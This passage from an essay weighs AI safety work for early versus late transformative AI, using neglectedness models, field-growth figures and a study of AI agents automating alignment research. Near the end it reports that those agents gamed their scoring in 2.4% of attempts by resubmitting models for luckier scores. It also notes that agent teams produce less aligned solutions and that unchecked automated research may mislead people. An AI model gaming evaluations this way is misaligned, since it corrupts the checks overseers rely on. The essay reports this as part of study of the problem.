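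The assumption about later work can still determine the choice between shorter periods, even when it no longer determines the choice between S and L. Ord's figures give a 20% chance of transformative AI in the next five years and 30% between then and 2038. Suppose that past and present work is equally useful in both periods, but that the problem receives three times as much total work if AI comes in the second. The first model then favours the earlier period by 2 to 1, while the second favours the later one by 3 to 2. For someone choosing between a one-year project and a five-year project, this comparison matters more than the one between S and L.

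### Which scenario has received more work?

The multiplier of 3 in the second model comes from the estimate that L had received three times as much work as S by 2015. Most of the work on AI safety has happened since then. An automated classification of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences found 9 on AI safety in 2019, 744 in 2025, and 999 at the two conferences held so far in 2026. About nine in ten of the safety papers since 2019 appeared in 2024 or later.

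Much of this research looks more useful for AI that resembles today's. Nearly three quarters of the papers are about interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), alignment training, adversarial robustness or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Researchers can do all of this work on existing models. Only 27 of the 2,328 papers are about agent foundations, the abstract theory of goal-directed systems, although a good deal of safety work appears outside these conferences.

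So S may well have now received as much work as L. If it has, the second model favours S only when S has at least a 50% chance, given that one of the two occurs. If S has received three times as much work as L, it needs at least a 75% chance. With equal amounts of work and Ord's forecast, work on S and L is about equally valuable in the second model, but the first model still favours S by more than 10 to 1. The assumption about later work would then matter again for people who share his forecast.

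Ord suspects that the people already working on AI risk hedge strongly against its early arrival, and may even be betting on it, but he isn't sure because it is hard to see everything they are doing. Another commenter on his essay disagreed that they hedge well, arguing that they do too much alignment research and too little to delay dangerous AI. Both could be right, since "work on S" covers very different projects, and one can have many people working on it while another has none.

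Work on S can also help in L. A third commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who thinks most people should focus on early AI, expected work on S to transfer fairly well to L, and better than work on L transfers to S. Suppose that an extra unit on S does half as much for L as a unit aimed at L, and that work on L does nothing for S. With equal past work and a likelihood ratio of 0.8, a unit on S is worth 0.8 times as much as a unit on L without the transfer and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 times as much with it, so the transfer changes the preference from L to S.

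The same commenter thought short timelines offer more leverage for reasons besides neglect. Research is easier to aim when less will have changed by the time people use it, which is the relevance ratio again. The commenter also expects early AI to be riskier. Neither model includes this, since both assume the problem is equally likely to need solving in S and L. But greater risk doesn't always make extra work more valuable. If an early catastrophe is almost certain whatever we do, one more researcher will hardly change the outcome.

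### Where did the new researchers come from?

The second model's results depend on the assumption that earlier safety work caused the field's growth. The number of full-time technical staff at AI safety organisations rose from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025. The number of staff in policy, governance and advocacy rose from about 100 to about 500, though part of that rise probably comes from a wider count. Both counts leave out many academics who work on safety outside these organisations.

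The field was tiny in 2015. Of about 70 technical organisations and research groups on a list from 2025, five existed by the end of 2015, and nearly two thirds started in 2022 or later. Yearly funding is harder to track, but the head of Manifund estimated that it had reached hundreds of millions of dollars a year by 2025.

The timing suggests that AI progress drove a large part of the growth. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and the largest technical group on the list, the UK government's AI Security Institute, started a year later. The government is unlikely to have set it up if AI had not been improving. But without earlier work on AI risk, the government might have known less about what such an institute should study and had nobody to hire.

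Conference papers give a rough idea of how much of the growth came from the organised safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. Papers without such a link therefore made up about 85% of the increase.

Earlier safety work may have caused more than 15% of the growth, or less. A student with no link to any safety organisation may have chosen a topic because of a paper that one of them published, and the count misses links that authors mention only in passing. On the other hand, an AI company that needed reliable products might have hired its safety researchers without any prompting from the safety community. Still, the organised community's shrinking share makes it less plausible that the field grows mainly because that community recruits people into it.

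If the field doubles every three years, it will grow eightfold by 2035. If past work drives half of that growth, one extra unit of work today becomes 2.8 units by 2035. If past work drives only 15% of it, the extra unit becomes 1.4 units, and most of its value in S would come from the work itself, as in the first model.

Philanthropic money for safety research is so concentrated that one decision can make a visible difference. The 2026 papers and their predecessors credit Open Philanthropy 120 times and no other philanthropic funder more than about ten times. A grantmaker of that size can cause growth that a small donor or a single researcher can't, so no single value of g applies to everyone in the field.

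### Research by AI systems

AI systems may do most future safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents can do some of it now. The tests covered ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read a shared survey of the literature, proposed training methods, and tried each one on a small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the results on several benchmarks, and the agents then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

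The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison wasn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

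The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A million dollars would buy about 125 years of agent work or a little over three years of human work, at 2,000 hours a year. An hour of agent work is worth less than an hour of a researcher's, and the $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips that train the models. But at these prices, AI systems could supply most of the research ever done on the problem, whether or not anybody works on it today.

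The effect on the first model depends on whether people have time to use such systems before the deadline. Suppose people alone would do 100 units of work in S and 1,000 in L, and AI systems can add 10,000. For the last two columns, suppose also that later work is fixed.

| When AI systems add their work | r(L)/r(S) | v(S)/v(L), expert panel | v(S)/v(L), Ord (ratio of 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 3.6 | 16 |
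| Before either deadline | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Only before the later deadline | 110 | 40 | 180 |

If AI systems do most of the research in both scenarios, S is hardly more neglected than L, and L is the better target under the panel's forecast even if the amount of later work is fixed. An extra unit of direct work on S would also lose 99% of its value, which weakens the case for doing research early. If AI arrives too suddenly for anyone to use it for safety research, the few people working now matter even more.

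The most important quantity is therefore the time between AI that can do useful safety research and AI that is dangerous without that research. The gap between an Automated Coder and TED-AI roughly approximates this. The AI Futures Project recently made very short gaps less likely in its model, because companies need time to retrain their systems with each improvement. Even so, Halstead thinks unknown bottlenecks might lengthen the shortest gaps to only six months. Six months is a long time for the kind of research that Chen and colleagues studied, with 48-hour runs, but it may be very short for research that needs new computing hardware, agreement between companies, or experiments that take weeks.

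The discussion so far has left out evidence that AI labour depends on earlier human work. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. This compares a single run with the review to a single run without it, so it is only suggestive. But the agents' proposals also drew heavily on existing work. For sycophancy, 98% followed an approach that human researchers had published in 2023, and for power-seeking, 95% used an established family of training methods.

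The agents also need benchmarks. Every run relied on existing ones, and training against only one didn't produce an improvement that carried over to others. Without a way to measure a fault, an agent can't tell whether its method works. A good benchmark built today could therefore improve a lot of later research. If it makes 10,000 units of AI research 0.1% more useful, it adds the equivalent of 10 units.

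Work of this kind behaves much as in the second model. When AI systems do nearly all the research, raising their productivity by 0.1% raises total work by 0.1%, whether the total is 10,000 units or a million. With logarithmic returns, the gain is the same in both cases. If the improvement is equally large in S and L, only their likelihoods matter, and the panel's forecast favours L while Kokotajlo's favours S. The improvement doesn't require anyone to work an extra hour, so the assumption that later work is fixed can still hold if we apply it only to the amount of work. It fails under Cotton-Barratt's stricter wording, which adjusts later work for relevance.

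The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human-written idea and in 30 where they chose their own direction. This suggests that experts needn't save their specific ideas for future AI systems to try. But all the agents had read the same human literature, so the experiment didn't test whether they need the field's accumulated knowledge, and it provides little evidence about the value of building methods and benchmarks now.

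Benchmarks could also lose their value if AI systems learn to build them. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would automatically turn a few examples of a new fault into a realistic test. If such a tool works in 2029, a benchmark finished in 2027 brings the research forward by two years at most.

Present work looks most needed on problems where success is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because people may not notice their mistakes. Even on the easier problems, the agents cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a luckier score. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports that teams of AI agents find more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. A million hours of research that nobody can check might add little to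 total work, or mislead people into thinking they have solved the problem. Research now on how to check it could determine how much those hours contribute.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, and Anthropic sells the models in question. The methods and code are public, so others can test the claims about measurable faults, but nobody can yet test claims about the problems that more capable future systems may pose.

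### The case for slow projects

Ord's essay doesn't use either of the 2015 models, but it gives reasons to keep working on L even if AI may well come soon. Some projects, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department, need five to ten years to produce results. He guesses that if such a project looks like somebody's best option before they consider AI timelines, it will still be their best option about half the time once they do. A person's best option is often several times better than their second best, which can outweigh a 20% or even 50% chance of being too late.

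He gives examples of slow projects that grew large. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples show that one person can sometimes lead to a lot of later work. They don't show how often that happens, because they are founders' successes and the essay leaves out the many organisations that never grew.

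Ord also argues that if the deadline is late, the world would be very different by then. By 2035, the leading AI companies, the core technology and the US president could all be different. This would make projects that depend on today's companies and politicians less relevant. Training people would lose less of its relevance, because people can adapt. Ord advises against summarizing a forecast as a single year, because people may dismiss the forecaster if that year passes without incident.

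He concludes that the world does too little to prepare for early AI, while the people most concerned about the risk may do too little to prepare for AI that comes late. A government with no plan for the next five years and a safety researcher whose colleagues have two-year projects could therefore accept the same forecast, yet the government would have good reason to prepare more for early AI and the researcher to prepare more for late AI.
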